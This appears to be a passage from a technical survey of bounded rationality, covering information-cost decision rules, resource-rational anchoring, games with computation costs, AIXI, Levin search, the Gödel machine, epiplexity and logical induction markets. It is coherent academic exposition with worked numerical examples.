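Let p₀(a) be the probability that the agent would take action a without deliberating, and p(a) the probability after deliberating. In Ortega and Braun (2012), *Thermodynamics as a Theory of Decision-Making with Information Processing Costs*, the agent chooses p to maximise

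Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/p₀(a))

The first sum is expected utility. The second is the divergence between the new policy and the default, which is zero if they are the same and grows as they differ more. Each unit of divergence subtracts 1/β from the objective, so the penalty for deliberation is small when β is high.

To find the best policy, consider adding a little probability to action a. Per unit added, this brings U(a) in utility and adds (1/β)(ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) + 1) to the cost. At the maximum, the difference between the two must be the same for every action, or the agent could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So for any two actions a and b,

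ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b)) = β(U(a) − U(b))

This means that ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) equals βU(a) plus a constant. Taking exponentials, and dividing by a total Z so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the softmax rule:

p(a) = p₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

Suppose there are two actions, with utilities of 1 and 0. The table gives the probability of choosing the better one.

| β | Default chance of the better action: 50% | Default chance of the better action: 10% |
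|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94% |

When deliberation carries a heavy penalty, an agent with a bad habit mostly keeps it. As β approaches zero, the agent follows the default, and as β grows without limit, it always takes the better action. Perfect rationality is therefore the limiting case in which information carries no penalty. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) shows that replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence gives the same rule.

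Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three conditions on the cost of changing an agent's information. The cost must depend only on the probability of the outcome the agent settles on, rise as that probability falls, and add up over successive steps. Narrowing eight equally likely options to one therefore costs three times as much as narrowing two to one, because it takes three halvings.

They also interpret the cost physically. Confining a gas molecule to half its box fixes one bit of information and requires a minimum amount of work. But they allow the work per bit to differ for a coin, a door or a train, so β has to be measured separately for each kind of agent. Bhandari treats the parallel with physics as shared mathematics, with no literal temperature involved.

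### Does a price on information measure computation?

Suppose someone picks a 500-digit odd number that is equally likely to be prime or composite. One agent must say which it is, and another must say whether its second-to-last digit is even. Both start with a 50% chance of being right and end up certain, so each gains one bit of information. A model that measures thinking by information gained therefore assigns the same amount to both, even though the first agent carried out a long calculation and the second read a single digit.

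Halpern and Pass give an example in which the difference is very large. A valuable secret is in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits, and someone offers to sell the first 20. By the usual definition, these digits have no value because they reveal nothing about the secret itself. Yet they reduce the number of combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. An information-cost model would assign them some value, since the agent would have only 20 bits left to find. But it would treat the remaining task as half as large, when the work actually falls by a factor of about a million.

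Changing the formula for divergence would not fix this. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes deliberation as transforming a prior distribution into a posterior and writes the processing cost as a function of the two. Any such function assigns the same cost to a short calculation and a long one if both turn the same prior into the same posterior.

Recent work in complexity theory strengthens the objection. In Liu (2026), *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, a decision-maker sees a signal and knows exactly how it was produced, like an investor who understands a company's accounting procedures but sees only the published result. To choose well, the decision-maker must work out from the procedure what the signal implies about the true state.

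Liu proved, under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve efficiently, that no efficient method can always choose the best action unless one action is best in every state. This holds even when there are only two possible signals. Such a signal carries at most one bit, so a model that penalizes each bit of information assigns at most a small penalty to using it, even though working out what the signal means may be infeasible.

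Settling for a good choice is still intractable if the method must do well after every possible signal. Liu shows that the agent then can't efficiently guarantee any improvement over ignoring the signal. The problem becomes tractable if the number of possible signals is limited and the method may occasionally fail, because the agent can simulate the procedure many times and learn roughly what each signal implies. The hardness results are for the worst case, and many real signals are easier to interpret, but they show that the amount of information in a signal is distinct from the difficulty of using it.

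Lowering β for harder problems would give the right penalties, but setting β would then require knowing how hard each problem is, which is what a theory of computational effort should explain. Penalizing information makes more sense when the limit is on information, as with a narrow communication line, a small memory or a shopper who can't keep track of every price. For an agent that has all the facts but too little time to work through them, the penalty is at best a rough substitute for counting steps.

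### Resource-rational analysis of human judgement

Psychologists use similar models to explain human behaviour. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths developed, researchers define the problem a person faces and specify which mental operations are available and how much time or effort each takes. They then derive the best strategy and compare it with what people do.

Anchoring is one apparent mistake that such an analysis might explain. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw a 10 and 45% in the group that saw a 65.

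On the resource-rational account, people start from an anchor number and adjust their estimate in steps, each of which takes time. Suppose the anchor is 20 points from the estimate a person would reach with unlimited thought, each adjustment halves the remaining gap, and each point of error carries a penalty of 1. The first four adjustments are then worth 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. If the time each adjustment takes is worth 2, the person should make three and stop 2.5 points short. If it is worth 4, the person should make two and stop 5 points short. The best strategy leaves the estimate biased towards the anchor, and the bias grows with the value of time.

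Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues tested this prediction in *Empirical Evidence for Resource-Rational Anchoring and Adjustment* (2018). They used an estimation task, controlled what participants knew, and varied the cost of time and the cost of error separately. In both experiments, participants adjusted less when time cost more and adjusted more when errors cost more, whether they came up with the starting number themselves or the experimenters provided it.

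This is fairly good evidence that people adjust their effort to its costs, though other theories also predict that people in a hurry will think less. Tversky and Kahneman's own results are harder to explain this way, since paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect. Extra thought may not have helped much because people knew almost nothing about the membership of the United Nations.

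Russell's remark about making enough assumptions also applies to costs, since a researcher could fit them to almost any behaviour. Halpern and Pass show that this is true for games. Any way of playing that a computer could carry out can be made the best strategy for each player, whatever the others do, by giving every alternative a high enough cost. They reply that people do keep using strategies they know are not the best, because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but it justifies only the cost of switching strategies.

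A good fit also does not show that the agent is optimising anything sensible. Economists have long treated certain regularities in how shoppers respond to prices as signs that shoppers maximise utility. Bhandari derives the same regularities for any consumer whose choices follow the softmax rule, even if an arbitrary function replaces the consumer's preferences.

The anchoring experiments at least varied the costs directly. Halpern and Pass suggest another test of this kind, based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Earlier explanations of cooperation limited the number of internal states a player could have, but the strategies involved were complicated. Halpern and Pass instead reduce a player's payoff for using memory, and consider tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The only way to do better against it is to cooperate until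 the last round and then defect, which requires counting the rounds.

In Halpern and Pass's version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, betraying in the last of N rounds gains 2δᴺ, where payoffs are multiplied by δ each round. With 100 rounds and δ = 0.9, that is about 0.00005, so even a tiny deduction for using memory makes it not worth counting the rounds. If this is why people cooperate, showing them how many rounds remain should make them cooperate less. Halpern and Pass proposed this experiment but did not run it.

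### Games in which thinking has a price

When computation reduces each agent's utility, a game between several agents may have no Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has exactly one, in which both players choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

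In Halpern and Pass's version of rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Using a program that always plays the same move subtracts 1 from a player's score, and using one that randomises subtracts 2. If the opponent chooses among the three moves with equal probability, every move breaks even on average before the subtraction. A player who also randomises therefore averages −2, and one who always plays rock averages −1. Always playing rock is better against this opponent, but it loses to one who plays paper.

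The argument covers every other case too. A random strategy's average winnings can never exceed those of the best single move against the same opponent, and the single move avoids the extra charge for randomising. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if each player sticks to one move, at least one of them is losing or drawing and could win by switching. This game therefore has no equilibrium, however small the extra charge is.

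There can be no equilibrium even without a direct penalty for randomising. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty and later ones do. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities that are whole-number multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it can't produce exactly one-third. The players therefore can't randomise equally within the first 10,000 steps, and there is again no equilibrium.

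Players can still get extremely close to choosing each move with equal probability. A program could toss the coin twice and play rock after two heads, paper after heads then tails, scissors after tails then heads, and try again after two tails. It could give up and play rock after 5,000 failed attempts, which has a 1 in 4⁵⁰⁰⁰ chance of happening. An opponent could gain almost nothing by exploiting this slight bias towards rock. Halpern and Pass also proved that an equilibrium always exists if randomising is free and the players choose from a finite set of programs. The rock-paper-scissors result therefore mainly shows that theorems about unlimited players may not apply to limited ones.

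The regress returns in a different form in these games, which penalise players for running their programs but not for working out which program is best. Players also already know the penalty for each program. Halpern and Pass think this is reasonable when players have a lot of experience with a game. For less familiar games, they suggest giving each player a few programs that it already understands, including one that searches for more. The games could also penalise players for calculating probabilities and utilities, but Halpern and Pass recognise that it would then be unclear what counts as an optimal decision for a player who has not yet calculated them.

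## Universal agents with limits on time and program length

Bounded optimality requires a designer to specify the environments an agent will meet, and metareasoning requires a list of the computations available to the agent. Theories of universal agents are meant to avoid both requirements. Researchers start with an agent that could handle any computable environment if it had unlimited computing power, then look for a version that a finite machine could run.

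### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an ideal agent called AIXI. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept that includes a numerical reward. It aims for the highest total reward up to some horizon. Maximising expected reward in the usual way requires knowing how likely each percept is after each action, but AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its environment.

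AIXI therefore considers every program that could be producing its percepts. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. No program in the language is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to at most 1. Shorter programs weigh more, which is a version of Occam's razor that Hutter took from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Programs that would have produced different percepts from the ones observed drop out. AIXI then finds the policy p (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises

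Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(p, q)

where the sum covers the remaining programs and R(p, q) is the reward that p would collect from q between now and the horizon. It takes the first action of that policy and repeats the calculation in the next cycle.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If action A earns 1 under the first program and nothing under the second, and action B earns nothing under the first and 5 under the second, A has an expected reward of 0.8 and B has an expected reward of 1, so AIXI chooses B.

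Infinitely many programs fit any history, so no computer can run AIXI. A program has to be run to find out whether it fits, but some programs never produce their next output, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. A computer can keep adding programs to the sum as they produce the right percepts, and its choice of action will eventually settle on AIXI's. But it can never verify that this has happened, and Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow.

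### What AIXI is best at

In Russell and Subramanian's terms, AIXI is the perfectly rational agent for the class of all computable environments, where each program q has a probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ(q)). It is optimal relative to those weights. Whether the weights are good is a separate question, and the answer differs for prediction and action.

Universal mixtures predict very well. Solomonoff showed that if a computable process generates a sequence of bits, the expected total of the mixture's squared errors is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for that process. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is about 350 however long the sequence is, so the errors must eventually become negligible.

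Nothing similar holds for agents, as Hutter shows with two examples. One has about a million possible 20-bit passwords, only one of which earns a reward. Describing that password takes 20 bits, but any agent may need about a million attempts to find it. In the other, the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0, and nothing indicates which action leads where. Every agent does as badly as possible in one of the two versions. Hutter's more realistic example is a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out, so it has no time to learn that it needs charging.

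AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for those it never tries. Hutter expected AIXI to be optimal in some strong sense but had not yet proved it. He did prove that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This follows almost at once from the definition, since any such policy would have a higher weighted average and AIXI already has the highest. Pareto optimality is also a weak property, since both first actions in the heaven and hell example satisfy it.

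The weights also depend on the programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Hutter regards this dependence as slight, and for prediction the evidence eventually outweighs it. But in the heaven and hell example, the language determines which action AIXI takes, and AIXI can't reverse that action whatever it later observes.

### AIXItl

Hutter considered making AIXI computable by keeping only environment programs below a certain length and running time, but found this inadequate because the agent would still plan by working through every possible sequence of actions and percepts. In chess, it would be guaranteed to match only other players that search exhaustively, which play poorly when time is short.

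His alternative, AIXItl, searches over policies instead of environments. It considers every policy program at most l bits long that takes at most t steps of computation per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. AIXItl runs them all and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Without a check on estimates, AIXItl would always choose a policy that output an enormous one. It therefore accepts a policy only if there is a proof, at most l_P bits long, that the policy's estimate never exceeds the average reward it would get under AIXI's weights. If rewards are never negative, one way to meet this condition is to simulate as many environment programs as time allows and count only the reward found in those, since leaving out the rest can only lower the estimate.

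Before its first action, AIXItl writes out every string of l_P bits, checks which are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the policies those proofs refer to. It then runs those policies in every cycle, which takes time of order t × 2ˡ per cycle.

A 100-bit program is only as long as about a dozen letters of text, far too short for any interesting policy. Yet there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible programs of that length. If each may use a billion operations per cycle and the computer performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, one cycle could take about 40 trillion years. Even with a single operation per program, a cycle could take 40,000 years, and each additional bit of length would double the time.

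The preparation takes even longer, because a proof about a policy is usually much longer than the policy. Checking all proofs of up to l_P bits takes on the order of l_P² × 2^(l_P) steps, or about 10³⁰⁷ for 1,000-bit proofs. Hutter called the factor of 2ˡ unreasonably large and thought AIXItl could run, at best, in toy environments.

AIXItl exceeds the time limit t, so it is not the best program for a machine with that limit. Hutter's theorem compares it with policies that run within the limit, much as Russell and Subramanian compared a program on a faster machine with its rivals on a slower one. Their doubling construction needed a machine four times faster, while AIXItl needs one about 2ˡ times faster, not counting the preparation.

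The theorem also measures success by the estimates that policies can prove. AIXItl would pass over a program that plays excellent chess but can prove almost nothing about its prospects, and choose a worse player that can prove a higher estimate. Since AIXItl may switch policies in any cycle, each policy must be able to continue what another has started, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

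Hutter argues that AIXI reduces AI to "(mere) computational questions" and gives a standard from which people can derive more limited models. Solomonoff's uncomputable theory of prediction is a precedent, since it led to the minimum description length principle, a practical method that prefers the model giving the shortest total description of the data. This argument is a reasonable defence of AIXI as a definition, but AIXItl is harder to defend as a design, because the designer of a finite machine has to answer those computational questions.

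### Levin search and the fastest algorithm

AIXItl needs a lot of computation because it tries every short program. Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, does the same for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks their outputs. If a program of ℓ bits can find and check the answer in time T, Levin search takes at most 2^ℓ × T.

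The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the number being factorised, so it is a constant, which asymptotic guarantees omit. For a 100-bit program that takes a millisecond, the time limit is about 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) gives an example of how weak asymptotic guarantees can be. A very simple version of Levin search runs the first program on a list every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. The tenth program gets one step in 1,024, and the hundredth gets one in about 10³⁰. A more careful version divides the time better, but it is itself a program on the simple version's list. The simple version is therefore slower by at most a constant factor and has the same asymptotic performance. Hutter still recommends the careful version in practice because that constant is large.

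His own algorithm also covers problems whose answers are slow to check, and almost removes the multiplying factor. It starts from a program or specification that defines the right answers, and divides its time among three processes:

- 10% goes on listing proofs, to find any that show that another program always gives the same answers and finishes within a stated time.
- 10% goes on calculating those time limits for the current input.
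- 80% goes on running the program with the lowest limit so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on until it finishes.

For any program p that has such a proof, the total time on an input x is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit for p, and the constants c and d depend on p but not on x.

Hutter illustrates this with the multiplication of two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ operations by the standard method. Nobody knew whether a method taking about n² log n operations existed. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the method.

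The constant c, however, is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² for a proof of L bits, or about 10³⁰⁹ steps for a 1,000-bit proof. The factor of 5 therefore describes the running time well only on inputs for which the best program would take more than about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and warns that notation that omits such constants can be severely misleading.

The algorithm also competes only with programs that have proofs. This restriction is necessary because Manuel Blum had shown that, for some problems, every program has a faster alternative. As Hutter says, the restriction also rules out any problem without a formal specification. That includes holding a useful conversation and much of the work that people want AI to do.

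### The Gödel machine

Hutter's algorithms have enormous constants partly because they can never change their own search procedure. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that can rewrite its search procedure. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's initial software, its utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment.

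The searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it at a certain time would give higher expected utility than carrying on. When it finds both, the machine switches. The new program may rewrite all of the software, including the proof searcher.

The value of keeping the current code includes the chance of finding a better replacement later. Suppose a rewrite would add 10 to expected utility, but another hour of searching would find one that adds 15, and the delay would lose 1. Waiting would then add 14, so there is no valid proof that switching now is better, and the machine keeps searching. For this reason Schmidhuber calls every rewrite the machine makes "globally optimal". The comparison covers only what the current searcher would find if it continued, so this optimality depends on that searcher as well as on the axioms and the utility function.

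Schmidhuber illustrates the Gödel machine's advantage over AIXItl with an environment in which repeatedly pressing a lever earns the highest possible reward. AIXItl would earn nothing during its enormous preparation time. A Gödel machine that used AIXItl as its initial problem solver could find a short proof that it should abandon the preparation and press the lever. Because the preparation time is constant, it doesn't affect an asymptotic guarantee, but it does affect the machine's utility.

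Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent set of axioms is rich enough for arithmetic and can be listed by a program, some true statements cannot be proved from it. If one of those statements is that a particular rewrite would be useful, a Gödel machine cannot make that rewrite. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves that any rewrite is useful. With limited time and memory, it also cannot find proofs that are too long, so it misses the rewrites that depend on them. Schmidhuber's theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, and another of Gödel's results implies that the machine cannot prove this from the axioms themselves.

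Schmidhuber replies that where no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This is unconvincing, because programmers constantly replace software with versions that have done better in tests. His machine could also use test results, since its axioms may include probability theory, but it would have to prove from them that a rewrite was worthwhile, and that requires an axiom about how the tests relate to future tasks. Practical systems derived from the machine rely on tests without requiring a proof.

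The initial search is also slow. It applies Levin's method to programs that write proofs, which is better than listing proofs directly because a short program can write a long proof. But if the language has 64 instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, the search takes up to about 64²⁰, or 10³⁶, times as long as that program would. The machine can replace this searcher with a faster one only after the slow one has found a proof. Until then, it behaves like its initial problem solver with less computing time, so its performance depends on how good that solver is.

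### Counting the work that earlier results save

AIXI weights each environment program by its length, regardless of its running time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with a public key. A short program can decrypt it by searching for the factors of the key, so AIXI has very little to learn, but the search would take far too long on any real computer.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Peter Sunehag (2026) argues that this leaves out the benefit of doing a long computation once and keeping the result. A table of perfect moves for chess endgames has a short description, because it follows from the rules of chess, but producing it takes a great deal of computation. Once a player has the table, finding a perfect move takes very little.

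He measures this with two quantities. The least work is the smallest amount of computation a system needs to reach a given standard on a task with at most λ bits of help. Work-bounded complexity is the smallest number of bits of help it needs to reach that standard within a given amount of computation.

Halpern and Pass's example of a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits illustrates least work and work-bounded complexity. Suppose a system tries combinations in order and the right one comes last. If it is given the first λ digits, its least work is 2^(40−λ) attempts. If it can make only a million attempts, it must be given 21 digits, which is its work-bounded complexity, because 20 would leave slightly more than a million combinations.

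Sunehag defines a system's "grasp" as the standards it can reach with different amounts of computation, given a fixed amount of help. One system has a better grasp than another if it can reach every standard the other can, using no more computation. Often neither system has a better grasp, because one needs less computation to reach a low standard and the other needs less to reach a high one.

A system can improve its understanding of a problem by storing information other than answers. In one of Sunehag's examples, each cell in a row contains 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The task is to find a cell's value after T steps. Simulating every step takes T(T + 1)/2 updates, or 524,800 when T is 1,024. But after two steps, the neighbour's original value has been added twice and cancels out, leaving the cell's original value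 plus that of the cell two places to the right. The values in between cancel in the same way whenever the number of steps is a power of two. So for T = 1,024, a program that stores this rule can just add the cell's original value to that of the cell 1,024 places to the right.

Finding that shortcut takes additional computation. Sunehag describes a finite search that tries every program up to a certain length on a set of training tasks and keeps the one that completes them with the least total work. The candidates include an exhaustive method that always finishes, so the chosen program can't need more total work than that method on the training tasks, but it may be useless on others. Like AIXItl, the search has too many programs to try, since there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ binary programs of up to 100 bits.

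Sunehag's definitions are more useful for comparing finite machines than for finding the best one. In one of his examples, a language model does the same work per attempt in two different states, but succeeds on 10% of attempts in the first and 40% in the second. To be at least 90% sure of a success, it needs 22 attempts in the first state and 5 in the second. A designer can measure this difference, but finding the least work needed is much harder. Any successful run shows that a certain amount of work is enough, but showing that less would not be enough requires ruling out every other input the system could have received.

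### Epiplexity

If an agent can save work by learning from data in advance, its designer needs to know which data are worth learning from. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They argue that standard information theory gives poor answers because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For example, AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go better than any human, and its only data were games against itself. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, because the rules of the games and the learning algorithm are both short.

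Epiplexity is the amount of information in the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, among models the observer has the computing power to use. The total description includes the model itself and whatever the model fails to predict, which is called time-bounded entropy.

Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules for cells on a grid produce shapes that move and interact, shows why computing power matters. Suppose an observer could describe a recording of the game in three ways. (The figures are illustrative.)

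| Model | Length of the model | Left unpredicted | Total | Time to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 1,000 bits | 9,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 1 second |
| Shapes and how they behave | 3,000 bits | 5,000 bits | 8,000 bits | 1 minute |
| Exact rules | 500 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,500 bits | 1 year |

The epiplexity of the recording is 1,000 bits for an observer with one second. It is 3,000 bits for an observer with an hour, because that observer has time to model the shapes. It is only 500 bits for an observer with unlimited time, because that observer can simulate the rules and does not need to know about the shapes. A limited observer can therefore learn more from the data than the process that generated them contains.

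Random data have little epiplexity for any observer. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator also has little epiplexity for any realistic observer without the secret seed, even though a short program produced it.

Finzi and colleagues give a simple way to estimate epiplexity from a training run. They plot the model's loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new symbol, and take the area between this curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits to 2 over a million symbols and then stays there, the estimate is a million bits. The definition refers to the best model within the computing limit, which training may not find, so a different network or training method could give a different estimate for the same data.

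This makes epiplexity easier to use than anything else in this section, though for a narrower purpose. Finzi and colleagues report that their estimates correlate with how well models do on tasks unlike the training data, and help explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. They caution that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model has learned will be relevant to a particular task. The measure can help a designer choose training data, but it involves no actions or utilities, so it doesn't define a good decision.

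*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to financial markets. A risk model can learn a lot from a deterministic simulator of market crises if it has only the simulated results and must infer the patterns in them. If it also has the simulator's code, it may learn almost nothing more from the same results.

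## Beliefs about facts one has not had time to compute

Some of the universal agents can act only on what they have proved. AIXItl accepts a policy only if it has a proof about the policy's reward, and a Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Mathematicians can become more confident of a statement without proving it. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number. This doesn't prove the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly two, but it seems a good reason to be more confident of it. A theory of logical uncertainty should specify how much more confident to be.

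### Why ordinary probability gives no answer

Probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The definition of π implies each of its digits, so an agent that is certain of the definition must also be certain of every digit, even those nobody has computed.

One option is to apply this requirement only after someone has proved the implication. The philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a relaxation of this kind in 1967. It removes the contradiction but does not specify which probability to assign before there is a proof.

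Another approach is to spread probability over complete theories, which settle every question their language can express. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, leaves some questions open and can be completed in infinitely many consistent ways. In 1964 Haim Gaifman described the conditions under which probabilities for sentences amount to a distribution over these completions. Such a distribution can express doubt about a question that the axioms leave open. But every completion includes everything the axioms prove, including the value of each digit of π, so the probability that a given digit is a 7 must be 0 or 1. A reasoner would have to compute the digit to know which.

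A limited reasoner might still approximate such a distribution. In 2013 Hutter and others proposed one with many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no program can approximate it. Demski had proposed another in 2012 that a program can approximate, with probabilities that become consistent in the limit.

Consistency in the limit is a weak requirement, though. The hard part is assigning reasonable probabilities before a proof or calculation finishes. A program could give every sentence a probability of 0, list proofs one by one, and raise each proved sentence to 1. It would eventually be right about every theorem, but would give each one a probability of 0 until it found a proof. Another program could assign probability 1 both to a long calculation returning 0 and to the same calculation returning 1, until the calculation finishes.

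### Sentences as shares

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a test for such probabilities based on a stock market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every sentence, and a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A separate deductive process slowly produces theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

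The traders are computer programs. On day n, each trader may run for a time polynomial in n, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The trader then places orders to buy or sell, which may depend on prices up to and including that day's.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 90 cents, the price of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" is 5 cents, and the price of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. It pays $3.60 and receives $1.13, so it spends a net $2.47. Once the deductive process has proved that 1 + 1 = 2, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader owes nothing on the second sentence. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes $1 on the third and has gained 53 cents. If it is false, the trader has gained $1.53. The trader has therefore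 made money either way, even though nobody knows whether the conjecture is true.

To value a trader's holdings in general, Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits what the deductive process has proved so far, and calculate the trader's net worth under each. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all such labellings, never falls below some fixed amount but can rise without limit.

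If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. It would risk only what it spent before the proof appeared, and then gain 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove that at least one of two sentences is true but prove neither one individually. A trader who buys ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents, spends $5 on holdings worth at least $10.

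A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. The criterion weakens the standard used in the "Dutch book" argument for ordinary probability, that a rational person should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Taken literally, that standard requires logical omniscience, because a bookmaker who knows one more digit of π than the customer can always arrange such bets. The logical induction criterion requires protection only against strategies that a program can find in polynomial time, and it allows the market to lose a limited amount to each.

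### How the algorithm sets prices

The criterion is hard to meet mainly because the traders respond to the prices the algorithm sets. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would make money at any price.

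Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

The algorithm works through a list of all the polynomial-time traders and includes one more of them each day. It makes many copies of each trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that might make a copy lose more than its budget. It then combines the copies into a single large trader, called the trading firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can ever lose is

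Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = $2

where the sum covers every trader k and budget b. The limit matters because it prevents the losses of bad traders from hiding the unlimited gains of a good one. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.

The algorithm now only has to find prices that the firm cannot exploit. One rule for adjusting prices raises each price by the number of shares the firm would buy at current prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for nothing, and it can't profit from any of these.

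For example, suppose the firm has only two traders and one sentence, with price p. One trader buys 3 × (0.8 − p) shares and the other buys 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy 2.6 − 4p shares, which is zero at a price of 65 cents. This price is an average of the two traders' opinions, 0.8 and 0.2, weighted by how heavily they trade.

The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

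### The digits of π

Consider a series of claims that particular digits of π are 7s. The positions of the digits increase so quickly that no trader can compute a digit on the day its claim comes up. Suppose also that a tenth of the claims are true, both overall and in any subset a trader could pick out in advance. Nobody has proved that the digits of π behave this way, but they appear to.

If the price of new claims kept returning to 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time it did. It would receive 15 cents and have to pay out $1 one time in ten, for an average gain of 5 cents. To limit its risk, the trader could start with $1, put a tenth of its money at risk each time, and wait until the deductive process had settled one claim before trading on the next. A successful sale would then increase its money by about 1.8%, and an unsuccessful one would reduce it by 10%. After 1,000 sales,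 100 of them unsuccessful, it would have about $183. It could never lose more than its original dollar and its gains would have no limit, so it would exploit the market. (To satisfy the continuity condition, it would have to increase its orders gradually as the price approached 15 cents.)

If the price kept returning to 6 cents, a trader could buy instead and gain 4 cents a share on average. The market can avoid exploitation only if the prices of new claims approach 10 cents as the series continues. The price of any one claim still moves to $0 or $1 once somebody computes the digit.

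A series of claims can also be unpredictable in a way that makes reasonable probabilities look badly calibrated. Suppose claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own remote digit of π, and all the claims in the group are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each claim a probability of 50%. But if the group of a billion turns out to be true, about 90% or more of the claims so far will have been true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore guarantee that, among claims given a probability of around 80%, the proportion that are true approaches 80% if it converges. If it keeps swinging, as it might with these groups, they can guarantee only that it keeps returning to about 80%.

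### What else follows from the criterion

The other theorems have similar proofs, in which a trader exploits any market that lacks the desired property. The simplest is convergence, meaning that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents on each swing.

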